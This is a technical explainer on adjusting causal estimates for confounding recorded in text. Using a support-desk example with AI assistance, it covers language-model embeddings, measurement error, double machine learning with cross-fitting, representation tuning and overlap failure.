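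The two stronger conditions differ in what the representation must preserve: outcome-mean sufficiency requires only the mean outcome, while outcome-distribution sufficiency requires the whole distribution. Suppose the outcome is the time an agent spends on a ticket. With or without AI, billing tickets always take 30 minutes, and login tickets take either 10 or 50 minutes with equal probability. A representation that combines the two types preserves the mean of 30 minutes, so it is outcome-mean sufficient. It is not outcome-distribution sufficient, because only login tickets can take over 40 minutes. If agents use the AI more on login tickets, the AI will appear to increase the share of tickets that take over 40 minutes, even though it has no effect.

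For the average treatment effect on a given outcome, validity is sufficient, and Schulte and colleagues note that it is also necessary. Veitch and colleagues prove that it is enough to keep either the information that predicts the outcome or the information that predicts the treatment. A representation can also drop some of that information, as long as it keeps what is relevant to both the treatment and the outcome.

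A representation does not need to contain the confounder as a separate number. Christgau and Hansen give the example of an outcome that depends on a vector only through its length. The length alone is then outcome-mean sufficient, but no selection of the vector's coordinates is guaranteed to be enough. Their conditions concern information, so rotating or rescaling an embedding does not change whether it meets them. An embedding can therefore be sufficient even if none of its coordinates corresponds to anything like "difficulty".

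All three conditions compare the representation with the text. Schulte and colleagues assume that the text contains enough information to remove confounding. If it doesn't, the estimate will still be wrong even when the representation meets the strongest condition.

### Checking what a representation keeps

One way to ensure that a representation loses no information is to take it from a model that is reproducing the text. Imai and Nakamura (2025), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, prompt an open language model to repeat each document and extract the internal numbers from which it generates the words. They set the model up so that these numbers fully determine its output, which means the model could not reproduce the document unless the numbers contained all of its information.

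Imai and Nakamura tested how much the choice of text representation matters on 75,324 posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, asking whether having a post censored makes a user's later posts more likely to be censored. A post's content is an obvious confounder because censors react to it. With representations from Llama 3 and Gemma 3, the estimates showed that censorship raised the rate of later censorship. An embedding model from the Qwen3 family gave broadly similar results. But when they applied the same estimation procedure to embeddings from Sentence-BERT, an older model, censorship seemed to make later censorship less likely.

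Nobody knows the true effect, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which representation is inadequate. Imai and Nakamura therefore calculated what share of each post consisted of 60 keywords related to censorship, and added that share to the adjustment as a separate variable. If a representation already contains this information, adding it again should change the estimates little. The estimates based on Llama 3 changed by 0.7% to 8.4%, depending on the outcome, while those based on Sentence-BERT changed much more. An analyst of support tickets could do the same with, say, the number of earlier fixes that the customer mentions. This check can reveal that a representation has lost a specific piece of information, but only if the analyst thinks to test for it and the text contains it.

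Information kept in a text's representation does not help remove confounding if the model fitted to that representation does not capture it. Schulte and colleagues simulated a treatment and an outcome for 50,000 film reviews, making both depend on whether the review was positive. Using the same representation and the same standard estimation method, they got unbiased estimates with linear models and strongly biased ones with random forests, which average many decision trees.

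### When controlling for an embedding means controlling for topics

Most analysts use an off-the-shelf embedding, which takes less computing than reproducing every document with a language model. They usually assume that the embedding keeps enough information to remove confounding. In *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026), Freyaldenhoven instead uses a model of how texts arise to derive what an embedding keeps.

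In this model there are $K$ topics, each with its own probabilities for every word. A document $d$ has a *topic mixture* $\theta_d$, a list of $K$ shares that sum to 1. A ticket might be 70% about logins and 30% about exports, for example. The writer produces each word by drawing a topic according to these shares and then a word from that topic. The embedding of the document is the average of the embeddings of its words, and its expected value is

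$$\mu_d = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_{dk}\, c_k$$

where $c_k$ is the average embedding of a document that is entirely about topic $k$. If no two mixtures give the same $\mu_d$, an analyst who knows the embedding can work out the mixture, and the other way round. Controlling for the embedding is then the same as controlling for the topic mixture, so one is valid if and only if the other is.

This requires the embedding to have at least $K - 1$ dimensions. Suppose there are two topics and the embedding is a single number, 0 for a ticket entirely about logins and 10 for one entirely about exports. A ticket with an expected embedding of 3 must be 30% about exports. If a third topic, billing, has an embedding of 5, then a ticket entirely about billing and one split evenly between logins and exports both have an expected embedding of 5, and an analyst who controls for the embedding will treat them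 as the same. A second dimension can separate them. Two dimensions are enough for three topics because the shares sum to 1, so any two shares determine the third.

Modern embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions or more, and Freyaldenhoven expects this requirement to be easy to meet in practice, but having enough dimensions doesn't guarantee that different mixtures get different embeddings. Freyaldenhoven proves that they do for an embedding calculated in a particular way from how often words occur together in the analyst's own documents. For Word2Vec, a popular method from 2013, the quantity that the model is trained to fit provably preserves the differences between topics up to some distortion, but a trained model only approximates that quantity. A model trained on other texts, such as news articles, reflects the topics of those texts, which may differ from those of a support desk.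 The theory doesn't cover embeddings from transformers, the type of model behind today's AI systems, because it assumes an average of fixed word vectors, whereas transformers represent each word in its context. For nearly all the embeddings that an analyst would use today, the equivalence is therefore an assumption.

Many tickets and prompts are short, which is a further problem because the result is exact only for the expected embedding. The actual embedding differs from the expected one by an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of words, so a 25-word ticket has about four times the error of a 400-word one.

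The theorem also does not show that controlling for topics is enough. Two tickets may both be entirely about exports, one from a customer who has just noticed the problem and one from a customer for whom two fixes have already failed. If agents use the AI more on the latter, controlling for the topic mixture will not remove the confounding. The model ignores word order as well. "It worked before the update but not after" and "It worked after the update but not before" contain the same words, so an average of fixed word vectors cannot distinguish them, though only one of these customers still has a problem. A transformer may well distinguish them, but the theorem does not cover that ability.

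### A text that is right 80% of the time

In practice, a text often reveals the confounder imperfectly. In 2020, Keith and colleagues listed the effect of such errors on causal estimates as an open problem. The support desk example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the agents know how hard each ticket is, perhaps because they know the customer's account, but the analyst has only the message. The analyst can judge the difficulty correctly from the message 80% of the time, and mistakes are equally likely with and without AI. On average, the 1,000 tickets then divide as follows.

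| Tickets | With AI | Resolved | Without AI | Resolved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look easy (560) | 156 | 79.6% | 404 | 88.0% | −8.4 points |
| Look hard (440) | 264 | 58.6% | 176 | 71.8% | −13.2 points |

Averaging over all tickets gives 0.56 × (−8.4) + 0.44 × (−13.2) = −10.5 points, so the AI still appears to do harm. The raw comparison gave −16.7 points and the true effect is +5, so adjusting for the text removes only about 28% of the bias.

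The reason is that tickets that look alike are not alike. Of the tickets that look hard, 240 of the 264 handled with AI really are hard (91%), compared with 80 of the 176 handled without it (45%). *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* gives a formula for the resulting bias among cases with the same text $w$. With $\mu_t(x) = E[Y \mid T=t, X=x]$ for the average outcome given the true confounders $X$, the bias is

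$$\big(E[\mu_1(X) \mid T=1, w] - E[\mu_1(X) \mid w]\big) - \big(E[\mu_0(X) \mid T=0, w] - E[\mu_0(X) \mid w]\big)$$

The first bracket compares the outcomes of treated cases with the outcomes that all cases with the same text would have if treated. If agents had used the AI on every ticket that looks hard, they would have resolved 65.9% of them. They resolved 58.6% of the ones on which they did use it, a gap of −7.3 points. The second bracket makes the same comparison for untreated cases. Without the AI, agents would have resolved 60.9% of all tickets that look hard, but they resolved 71.8% of the ones they handled without it, a gap of +10.9 points. The bias is −7.3 − 10.9 = −18.2 points, which turns a true effect of +5 points into an estimate of −13.2.

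This bias would not arise if the agents had known only how hard each ticket looked from its message. Tickets that look hard would then be equally hard on average with and without AI, and the adjusted estimate would be 5 points, however misleading the messages were.

When the agents do know more, a text has to be very accurate before adjusting for it gives even the right sign. The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives:

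| Accuracy of the text | Adjusted estimate | Bias removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | −16.7 points | 0% |
| 80% | −10.5 points | 28% |
| 90% | −4.6 points | 55% |
| 95% | −0.5 points | 75% |
| 99% | +3.8 points | 94% |
| 100% | +5.0 points | 100% |

As with the raw comparison, more tickets won't help. Whether a better language model would help depends on where the mistakes come from. If the model misreads clear messages, a better one could be more accurate and move the analyst down the table. If a fifth of customers describe their problem misleadingly, no model can exceed 80% accuracy.

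Veitch and colleagues simulated confounding in Reddit comments. Their confounder combined a part that a model could infer from the text with a part that was random. As they increased the random share, the adjusted estimates moved away from the true effect, but they were closer to it than the unadjusted estimate at every level tested. However, both parts of the confounder pushed the estimate in the same direction, and real confounders may push in opposite directions. Suppose the difficulty of tickets makes the AI look 10 points worse than it is, and the most skilled agents' enthusiasm for the AI makes it look 8 points better. The raw comparison is then off by only 2 points. If difficulty can be inferred perfectly from the text but the agents' skill can't be inferred at all, adjusting for the text increases the error to 8 points.

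### Borrowing from more complete records

Sometimes an organization has complete records of past cases but only a text for each new one. The study behind the bias formula is about this situation in medicine. A company might develop a medical chatbot using clinical data with test results and full histories, then use it to advise patients who only type in their symptoms. The aim is to estimate the average benefit of a treatment for patients who write a given text.

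The study compares two ways of doing this. An analyst could compare treated and untreated patients with similar texts, which leads to the bias above. Or the analyst could first estimate the effect for each kind of patient from the complete records, where the confounders are visible, and then average over the kinds of patient who would write such a text:

$$\tau(w) = E[\,\tau(X) \mid W = w\,]$$

Here $\tau(x)$ is the effect for patients with confounders $x$. The text is now used only to predict which kind of patient wrote it and no longer has to remove any confounding.

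Suppose an engineer has graded the true difficulty of all 1,000 past tickets at the support desk, and the AI adds 10 points on hard tickets and nothing on easy ones. Of the tickets that look hard, 72.7% really are, so the AI adds an average of 7.3 points on them. On tickets that look easy, it adds an average of 1.4 points. A comparison based only on the messages would give −9.1 points for tickets that look hard and −9.6 for tickets that look easy, and a manager who relied on it would tell agents never to use the AI.

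Clinical datasets often lack the texts that such patients would have written, so the study's method uses a language model to produce them. It has three stages:

1. Using the complete records, estimate each patient's probability of treatment and expected outcomes, and combine these into an estimated effect for that patient.
2. Have a language model turn each patient's record into a description of 150 to 200 tokens (short pieces of text), for instance one in which the patient describes the symptoms without knowing any test results.
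3. Train a model to predict the estimated effects from embeddings of these descriptions, then apply it to the texts of new patients.

The researchers tested this on records from a stroke trial with 19,435 patients and an intensive-care database with 38,597, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true effects. On the stroke data, the method's error in the estimated effects was 0.116, about 40% lower than the 0.192 of the best method that learned from the descriptions alone. On the intensive-care data, its error was 0.179 compared with 0.274, about 35% lower. The method also did better with an older language model and with three different styles of description.

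These tests used descriptions written by a language model, and real patients may describe themselves differently. The study acknowledges this and suggests adapting the generated texts to real examples where some are available. The method also needs records that contain all the confounders for at least some past cases. A hospital may have records of blood pressure or kidney function, but few support desks will have records of how tired their agents were.

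## How is a language-model representation used to adjust an estimate?

Even if the text records the confounding and the representation keeps it, the analyst still has to turn hundreds of numbers per ticket into a single estimate. When the support desk's tickets were either easy or hard, the analyst could compare tickets within each group. But hardly any two tickets have the same embedding, so the analyst can't form groups of tickets with identical embeddings and compare within them.

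*Double machine learning* replaces the groups with predictions. The analyst fits two models on the representation, one to predict the outcome with and without the AI and the other to predict the propensity score. Statisticians call these *nuisance models* because they are only a step toward estimating the effect. The method then combines their predictions so that small errors in the two models largely cancel.

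### The procedure step by step

For a log of support tickets, the steps are:

1. Choose the moment of treatment. Every ticket needs one, including those handled without AI, so the moment when the agent opens the ticket works better than the moment when the AI first replies.
2. Keep only the text written before that moment, because the AI may have influenced anything written later.
3. Run each text through a language model and save the representation $Z_i$. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, gives 768 numbers.
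4. Divide the tickets at random into five parts, or *folds*.
5. Set one fold aside and fit both nuisance models on the other four.
6. Use the fitted models to compute a score for each ticket in the fold set aside.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until every fold has had its turn. The average of all the scores is the estimated effect.
8. Divide the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of tickets to get the standard error. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval.

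Steps 4 to 7 make up *cross-fitting*. A flexible model partly memorizes the tickets it was trained on, so its errors on them are smaller than on new ones. The score uses the model's errors to correct the estimate, and errors measured on the training tickets would make the correction too weak.

Random folds don't fully prevent this if the log contains many similar tickets from the same customer. *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem in a study of how prices affect demand on Amazon, where a product's price may change many times. (DML stands for debiased machine learning, another name for the method.) The study keeps all of a product's price changes in the same fold and allows for their similarity in the standard errors. An analyst of support tickets could do the same with tickets from the same customer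 or agent.

### The score for one ticket

Let $\hat\mu_1(Z_i)$ and $\hat\mu_0(Z_i)$ be the predicted outcomes of ticket $i$ with and without the AI, and $\hat e(Z_i)$ its predicted propensity score. The ticket's score is

$$\hat\psi_i = \hat\mu_1(Z_i) - \hat\mu_0(Z_i) + \frac{T_i\,\big(Y_i - \hat\mu_1(Z_i)\big)}{\hat e(Z_i)} - \frac{(1-T_i)\,\big(Y_i - \hat\mu_0(Z_i)\big)}{1-\hat e(Z_i)}$$

The difference $\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0$ is the outcome model's prediction of the AI's effect on this ticket. The two fractions correct that prediction using the observed outcome. For a ticket handled with AI, the correction is the gap between the actual and the predicted outcome, divided by the propensity score. If agents use the AI on a quarter of similar tickets, each one handled with AI represents four, so its gap is multiplied by four. The last fraction makes the same kind of correction for tickets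 handled without AI. It has a minus sign because a model that predicts too few resolved tickets without the AI overestimates the AI's effect.

Take a hard ticket that an agent resolved with the AI's help. Agents use the AI on 75% of hard tickets, and they resolve 55% of those with it and 50% without it. Suppose the propensity model is correct but the outcome model is too optimistic, predicting 70% with the AI and 50% without. The ticket's score is

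$$0.70 - 0.50 + \frac{1 - 0.70}{0.75} = 0.60$$

If the agent had failed to resolve it, the score would have been $0.20 - 0.70/0.75 = -0.73$. Neither number is a believable effect for a single ticket, and only the average over many tickets is meaningful. The calculation for all 400 hard tickets follows.

| Hard tickets | Number | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI, resolved | 165 | 0.60 | 99 |
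| With AI, not resolved | 135 | −0.73 | −99 |
| Without AI, resolved | 50 | −1.80 | −90 |
| Without AI, not resolved | 50 | 2.20 | 110 |
| All | 400 | 0.05 on average | 20 |

The scores average 0.05, which matches the true effect of 5 points, whereas the outcome model alone would have estimated 20 points. But the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.16, so the 95% interval is 5 ± 11.3 points, which is too wide to tell whether the AI helps. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 51,000 hard tickets.

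Some studies use a simpler version of the method, which Frauen and colleagues describe for data from language-model deployments. It predicts both the outcome and the treatment from the text and subtracts each prediction from the actual value. With $\hat r_i$ for what is left of the outcome and $\hat v_i$ for what is left of the treatment, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{\sum_i \hat v_i \hat r_i}{\sum_i \hat v_i^2}$$

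This version usually assumes that the AI has the same effect on every ticket. If the AI instead added 10 points on hard tickets and nothing on easy ones, this version would give an estimate of 4.4 points rather than the correct average of 4. It gives extra weight to hard tickets because agents split them more evenly between using the AI and not using it.

### Why errors in the two models multiply

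In the table, a correct propensity model fully made up for a bad outcome model. A correct outcome model also makes up for a bad propensity model, because the gaps then average out to zero whatever estimated propensities they are divided by. The score is therefore called *doubly robust*, although in practice both models will be somewhat wrong.

If the propensity model gives 0.60 for hard tickets instead of 0.75, the correction to the outcome model's 20 points is $-15 \times 0.75/0.60 = -18.75$ points instead of −15. The estimate is then 1.25 points, which is 3.75 too low. If both errors were half as large, the outcome model would be 7.5 points too high and the correction would be 12.5% too large instead of 25%. The estimate would then be 4.06 points, which is 0.94 too low, so halving the error in each model reduces the error in the estimate to a quarter.

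Aradillas Fernández and colleagues give the general formula. Let $\alpha = T/e(Z) - (1-T)/(1-e(Z))$ be the weight that the score gives to a ticket's gap, and let hats mark the fitted versions. For given fitted models, the bias is

$$E[\hat\psi] - \tau_Z = -E\big[(\hat\mu_T(Z) - \mu_T(Z))\,(\hat\alpha - \alpha)\big]$$

where $\tau_Z$ is the effect that perfect adjustment for the representation would give. In the example, the outcome error is 0.15 and the error in the weight is $1/0.60 - 1/0.75 = 0.33$. Both apply to the 75% of hard tickets handled with AI, so the bias is −0.75 × 0.15 × 0.33, or −3.75 points.

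The interval allows only for chance variation, which shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ as the number of tickets $n$ grows. The bias has to shrink faster than that, or the interval will eventually miss the right value. If the error in each nuisance model shrinks slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the product of the two errors, and therefore the bias, shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. With 10,000 tickets, $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01 and $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1, so each model can be roughly ten times less accurate than the final estimate. One model can be even less accurate if the other is more accurate. An estimate that relies on the outcome model alone can't tolerate errors this large, because its bias generally shrinks only as fast as that model's error.

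### What hundreds of dimensions do to the learning rate

Even a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ is hard to reach with an embedding. How fast a model can learn a function depends on the number of dimensions, $d$, and on the function's smoothness, $s$, the number of times it can be differentiated. Smoother functions are easier to learn. Schulte and colleagues compare the best possible rates under different assumptions. The last column of the table shows how much extra data is needed to halve the error when $d = 768$ and, where smoothness matters, $s = 2$.

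| What the analyst assumes about the function | Best possible error rate | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| It is smooth | $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$ | about $10^{116}$ times as much |
| It is a sum of smooth functions of one coordinate each | $n^{-s/(2s+1)}$ | 5.7 times |
| It is linear and only $p$ coordinates matter | $\sqrt{p\log(d/p)/n}$ | 4 times |
| It is smooth and the embeddings lie on a 12-dimensional surface | $n^{-s/(2s+12)}$ | 256 times |

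Schulte and colleagues argue that the assumptions in the second and third rows, which analysts often make for ordinary spreadsheet data, are unjustified for embeddings.

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates and the first is the ticket's difficulty. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees preserves the information in the embedding, but difficulty becomes $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ in the new coordinates, so it depends on both. With 768 coordinates, almost any rotation would spread difficulty over all 768.

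We have no reason to expect training to produce the convenient orientation. The network's next layer multiplies the representation $Z$ by a matrix of weights $A$. If a rotation $Q$ turned $Z$ into $QZ$, the weights $AQ^{-1}$ would produce the same output, because $AQ^{-1}QZ = AZ$.

Several popular methods can work poorly when an embedding spreads difficulty over many coordinates. The *lasso*, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, relies on only a few coordinates mattering. Random forests and boosted trees split the data on one coordinate at a time, so they have to approximate a diagonal boundary with many small steps. Ordinary linear regression makes the same predictions however the coordinates are rotated. Some embeddings may concentrate difficulty in a few coordinates, but an analyst can't count on that.

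Rotation preserves smoothness and *intrinsic dimension*, the number of dimensions of the surface on which the data lie. For example, a curved sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, although the room it is in has three dimensions. Schulte and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 12 for representations of chest X-rays with 1,024 coordinates, and earlier research also found low values for text. Neural networks can learn at a faster rate when the intrinsic dimension is low.

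But that rate is still too slow. With 12 dimensions and $s = 2$ it is $n^{-1/8}$, and reaching $n^{-1/4}$ would require a function that can be differentiated at least six times. Schulte and colleagues therefore also assume that the function is built in stages from simpler ones, each with few inputs. For example, the chance of resolving a ticket might depend on its difficulty and urgency, and each of those on a few features of the message. Neural networks can then learn fast enough if each of these simpler functions has fewer inputs than twice its smoothness. An analyst can't directly check this assumption in a real log.

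### Which nuisance models worked in tests

Schulte and colleagues ran several tests, including the film-review test described earlier, in which linear models succeeded and random forests failed. Positive reviews had a 70% chance of treatment and negative ones 30%, and the true effect was 2. Estimates from the lasso were also biased, as was every estimate that used only an outcome model, even a linear one. A similar test on chest X-rays, in which children with pneumonia were more likely to get the treatment, showed the same pattern.

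The researchers then made the confounding more complex by using a neural network to compress each representation into five numbers and making treatment and outcome depend on those numbers. Estimates from random forests were again strongly biased, and neural networks removed most of the bias. Among the neural-network estimates, only those from double machine learning had reliable confidence intervals. Using an outcome model alone produced intervals that were too narrow. Most of these comparisons rest on five simulations each, but a check with 200 simulations on the X-rays also supported double machine learning. When treatment and outcome depended on the product of all 1,024 coordinates, every method failed.

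*Reading Between the Lines* (Dawoud and El-Shamy, 2026), a working paper from the Egyptian Center for Economic Studies, compares boosted trees with neural networks on data from 2,000 simulated freelancers. The freelancers' ability and motivation influenced both whether they completed a training course and how much they earned. The true effect of the course was $557 a month. The unadjusted comparison gave $1,156, and adjusting for ordinary columns such as education and experience gave $866. Adding embeddings of the freelancers' profiles lowered the estimate to $690 with boosted trees and $615 with a neural network. A smaller network gave $552, within 1% of the true effect.

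That last figure overstates the neural network's accuracy. Dawoud and El-Shamy picked the smaller network because it came closest to the true effect, which they acknowledge would be impossible with real data. They also generated the profiles from templates that depended only on ability, so the profiles contained no direct information about motivation, and some of the remaining errors may have canceled out. The network's accuracy varied widely between professions. Its estimate for data scientists was $720, close to the true effect of $746, but its estimate for graphic designers was $543, where the true effect was $436. The evidence that the network outperforms boosted trees is stronger. Over ten runs, its average error was about 8%, compared with 17% and 23% for two kinds of boosted trees, although its results varied more from run to run.

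Plain linear models were enough for the simple confounding in the film reviews, so neural networks aren't always the best choice. An analyst with real data can compare several kinds of model by how well they predict the outcome and the treatment for tickets not used in training.

### Training a representation for the purpose

So far the language model has been used as it comes. Veitch and colleagues instead train it further on the analyst's own documents, so that its representation keeps what adjustment needs and drops much of the rest. Their version of BERT minimizes the sum of three errors:

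$$L = \big(Y - \hat\mu_T(Z)\big)^2 + \text{CrossEntropy}\big(T, \hat e(Z)\big) + L_{\text{language}}$$

Training uses three losses. The first measures how badly the model predicts the outcome, the second how badly it predicts the treatment, and the third how badly it guesses words hidden at random in the text. Guessing hidden words keeps the representation tied to the meaning of the text, which matters when there are too few documents to learn language from the outcomes and treatments alone.

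Veitch and colleagues tested the method on Reddit comments and computer science papers, with simulated outcomes. They estimated how labeling the author's gender affects a Reddit comment's score and how including a theorem affects a paper's acceptance. The table shows estimates that use only the outcome model.

| | Reddit comments | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| No adjustment | 1.24 | 0.14 |
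| BERT as it comes | −15.0 | −0.25 |
| BERT trained on outcome and treatment only | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| BERT trained on all three | 1.07 | 0.07 |

The regression fitted to the embedding must have introduced a large error of its own to produce the figure of −15.0, because an embedding that contained nothing about the confounder would have left the estimate near 1.24. Training BERT specifically for the adjustment avoided that error here, but it can also make an estimate worse. In another Reddit simulation, with weak confounding and noisy outcomes, the raw comparison gave 0.99, which was almost exactly right, while the specially trained BERT gave 1.50 or 2.07, depending on the formula.

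A model trained to predict the treatment can also pick up words that reveal it, such as a mention of the AI. *The Confounder Trap* therefore masks words that define the treatment before the text is given to the model. It still trains the model to predict the treatment from the remaining words, because confounders also predict the treatment.

### How a model tuned only to predict can drop a confounder

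*Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (Vafa, Athey and Blei, 2024) shows why tuning the representation only to predict the outcome, as developers usually do when adapting a language model, can fail. A representation can hold only limited information, and training keeps whatever improves the predictions most. The model may therefore drop a feature that strongly affects the treatment but barely affects the outcome, because it contributes little to the predictions.

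Suppose another support desk resolves about 75% of its tickets. Half of the tickets come with a log file, and agents resolve 3 percentage points fewer of these. They use the AI on 90% of tickets with a log file and 10% of those without one. Whether a ticket has a log file explains only about 0.1% of the variation in whether tickets are resolved, so a model tuned to predict resolution loses almost no accuracy by ignoring it. But ignoring it lowers the estimated effect of the AI by 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4 points, so if the true effect is 5 points, the analyst will estimate 2.6.

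Vafa and colleagues derive an exact formula for this bias. For the average treatment effect, Aradillas Fernández and colleagues give the corresponding version, with $W$ for the text:

$$\tau - \tau_Z = E\big[(\mu_T(W) - \mu_T(Z))\,(\alpha(W) - \alpha(Z))\big]$$

This is again a product of two errors, but they now come from what the representation leaves out, not from the fitted models. Better nuisance models and more tickets bring the estimate closer to $\tau_Z$, the effect that this representation gives, but they don't reduce the gap between $\tau_Z$ and the true effect. Tuning for prediction reduces only the outcome error in this formula. An analyst can't calculate the bias directly because $\mu_T(W)$ and $\alpha(W)$ are unknown for real texts.

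Vafa and colleagues studied the wage gap between men and women with the same career history. Estimating this gap involves the same mathematics as estimating a causal effect, with gender in place of the treatment and wages in place of the outcome, although the gap itself isn't a causal effect. They started with CAREER, a model trained on about 24 million résumés to predict a person's next job, and tried three ways of fine-tuning it for the wage gap. The first trains the model to predict wages and gender together, much like Veitch and colleagues' method. The second alternates between predicting wages and predicting gender. The third trains a representation to predict only the difference between men's and women's wages.

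In simulations based on real career histories, all three gave more accurate estimates of the gap than a model tuned only to predict wages. Their advantage was largest when many of the same features influenced both wages and gender. But training a model to predict both can make its wage predictions worse. On real data, the share of wage variation that the model explained fell from 51.5% to 46.8% when it was trained this way. An analyst who judged the models only by their wage predictions would therefore have chosen the training that gave less accurate estimates of the gap in the simulations.

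The doubly robust score did slightly worse in these simulations than an estimate based on the outcome model alone. Vafa and colleagues note that the doubly robust score can vary more when the propensity score is hard to estimate. Its advantages are guaranteed only in large samples.

### Tuning without spoiling the interval

Tuning a representation on the same tickets as the final estimate creates another problem, because the value being estimated then depends on the tickets. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues propose three solutions:

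- Fix the whole tuning procedure in advance, and tune a separate representation for each nuisance model within the training folds. This requires the fitted models to approach the best predictions that the procedure could produce, and to do so quickly enough.
- Tune one shared representation in each training fold on both kinds of error at once. This requires the folds to produce similar results.
- Set some of the tickets aside and use them to tune one representation for the outcome and one for the treatment. Then freeze both, join them and run the rest of the procedure on the remaining tickets.

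The last option works with any kind of tuning, but setting aside a fifth to a half of the tickets makes the standard error about 10% to 40% larger.

In the Amazon study, the choice of representation made little difference to the estimate. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues represented clothes and shoes by their descriptions, photographs, listed attributes or combinations of these, with and without tuning. In every case, they estimated that a 1% price increase lowered their index of demand by between 1.12% and 1.17%. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody knows the true effect, and all the representations could have missed the same confounder.

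### Asking for named confounders instead

An analyst can also have a language model answer a fixed list of questions about each text. For a support ticket, the questions might be how many earlier fixes the customer mentions, whether the problem affects several users, and how urgent it sounds. The analyst then adjusts for the answers as ordinary variables, instead of adjusting for an embedding.

People can check the answers, as they can with the classifiers that Keith and colleagues discussed. The nuisance models are also easier to fit because they learn from perhaps ten columns instead of 768. Each column has a fixed meaning, so the argument about rotation no longer applies, and the lasso or trees can be reasonable choices.

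The drawback is that the list contains only what the analyst thought of. The wage study suggests how much this can matter, although its named variables came from economists, not a language model. Before any adjustment, women earned 77.5% as much as men. Adjusting for standard summaries of a career, such as years of experience and broad occupation, raised this to 88.6%. Adding learned representations of the full career history raised it to between 90.4% and 93.4%.

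For example, the summaries missed what managers had done earlier in their careers. Managers who had been computer scientists or engineering technicians earned more than other managers, and 83% of that group were men. An economist could have added a column for earlier jobs, but only after suspecting that they mattered. We can't tell from the wage study exactly how much the summaries missed, because the true figure is unknown and the results from the three kinds of fine-tuning differed by up to 3 points.

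A language model can also guess the outcome and the treatment directly. In *Using LLMs to Directly Guess Conditional Expectations Can Improve Efficiency*, Engh and Aronow (2025) tried this on 333 eBay auctions of gold necklaces to estimate how a seller's feedback score affects the price. They gave GPT-5 mini the text and photographs of each listing, with the seller's details removed, and asked it to guess the price and, separately, the feedback score. They then added these guesses to the embeddings as extra inputs to the nuisance models.

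The standard error fell from 0.248 to 0.168, about the same reduction as they would have gotten from more than doubling the number of auctions. GPT-5 mini's guesses improved the predictions of the price but not of the feedback score. It estimated the price by first working out what the gold would be worth if melted down. Neither estimate of the effect was distinguishable from zero, so we can't tell from these auctions whether the guesses brought the estimate closer to the truth. The comparison may also overstate the benefit, because Engh and Aronow used the lasso on the embeddings, which Schulte and colleagues' argument suggests is a poor choice.

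Engh and Aronow suggest also asking for the quantities behind such a guess, like the weight of the gold, and adding them to the nuisance models alongside an embedding. These named confounders would make the most important information easy for the models to use, and the embedding could still capture some of what the analyst hadn't thought to ask about.

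## Why can a richer representation make an estimate worse?

Adding an embedding to a list of named confounders makes sufficiency more likely, because the analyst is less likely to have missed a confounder. But every extra detail about a ticket may also help predict whether the agent used the AI. If the representation predicts this almost perfectly, overlap fails, because hardly any ticket handled with AI has a similar one handled without it.

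The detail that destroys overlap may not be a confounder. Suppose customers' email signatures show their region, and tickets from one region go to a team that uses the AI on 99% of its tickets but is otherwise like the other teams. The region isn't a confounder, because it affects resolution only by changing whether the AI is used. An analyst who ignored the signatures could compare this team's AI-handled tickets with similar tickets that other teams handled without AI. If the embedding captures the region, the only comparable tickets are the 1% that this team handled without AI.

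### A hundred weak clues

No single detail has to be that revealing. Suppose half of all texts come from treated cases, and a representation records 100 independent yes/no features, such as whether a ticket mentions an invoice or includes a screenshot. Each feature is present in 60% of treated texts and 40% of untreated ones. Its presence multiplies the odds that the case was treated by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and its absence divides them by 1.5. For a text with $k$ of the 100 features, the odds are

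$$\frac{1.5^{k}}{1.5^{100-k}} = 1.5^{2k-100}$$

A typical treated text has 60 of the features, so its odds of treatment are $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,325 to 1. An analyst could expect to find one untreated case among several thousand such texts. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of features. The last column uses a common rule of thumb, which counts a text as comparable if its propensity score is between 0.1 and 0.9.

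| Features | Odds of treatment for a typical treated text | Comparable texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 to 1 | 82% |
| 20 | 5 to 1 | 56% |
| 50 | 58 to 1 | 22% |
| 100 | 3,325 to 1 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 11 million to 1 | 0.5% |

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, proved a general version of this result. They studied *strict overlap*, the condition that every propensity score lies between some $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, on which the usual guarantees for double machine learning depend. Strict overlap limits how much treated and untreated cases can differ on average across all the features. For $p$ independent yes/no features, with half the cases treated and $\eta = 0.1$, their formula gives

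$$\text{average difference} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\sqrt{0.25}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{0.1 \times 0.9} - 4} \approx \frac{1.33}{\sqrt{p}}$$

The limit is 13 percentage points for 100 features and 4.8 points for 768. The features in the example differ by 20 points, so strict overlap is impossible. A larger log would not change this, because the limit applies to the population the cases come from.

Real features are rarely independent, which can keep the comparison possible. A long message, an angry tone and a mention of failed fixes may all reflect the difficulty of a ticket. If agents at the invented support desk use the AI on 20% of easy tickets and 75% of hard ones, and only difficulty and chance affect their decision, then more detail about the message cannot push the true propensity score outside that range. D'Amour and colleagues prove this too. Whether the comparison remains possible depends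 on how well the text predicts the decision, and an embedding with 768 numbers may predict it no better than one with 100.

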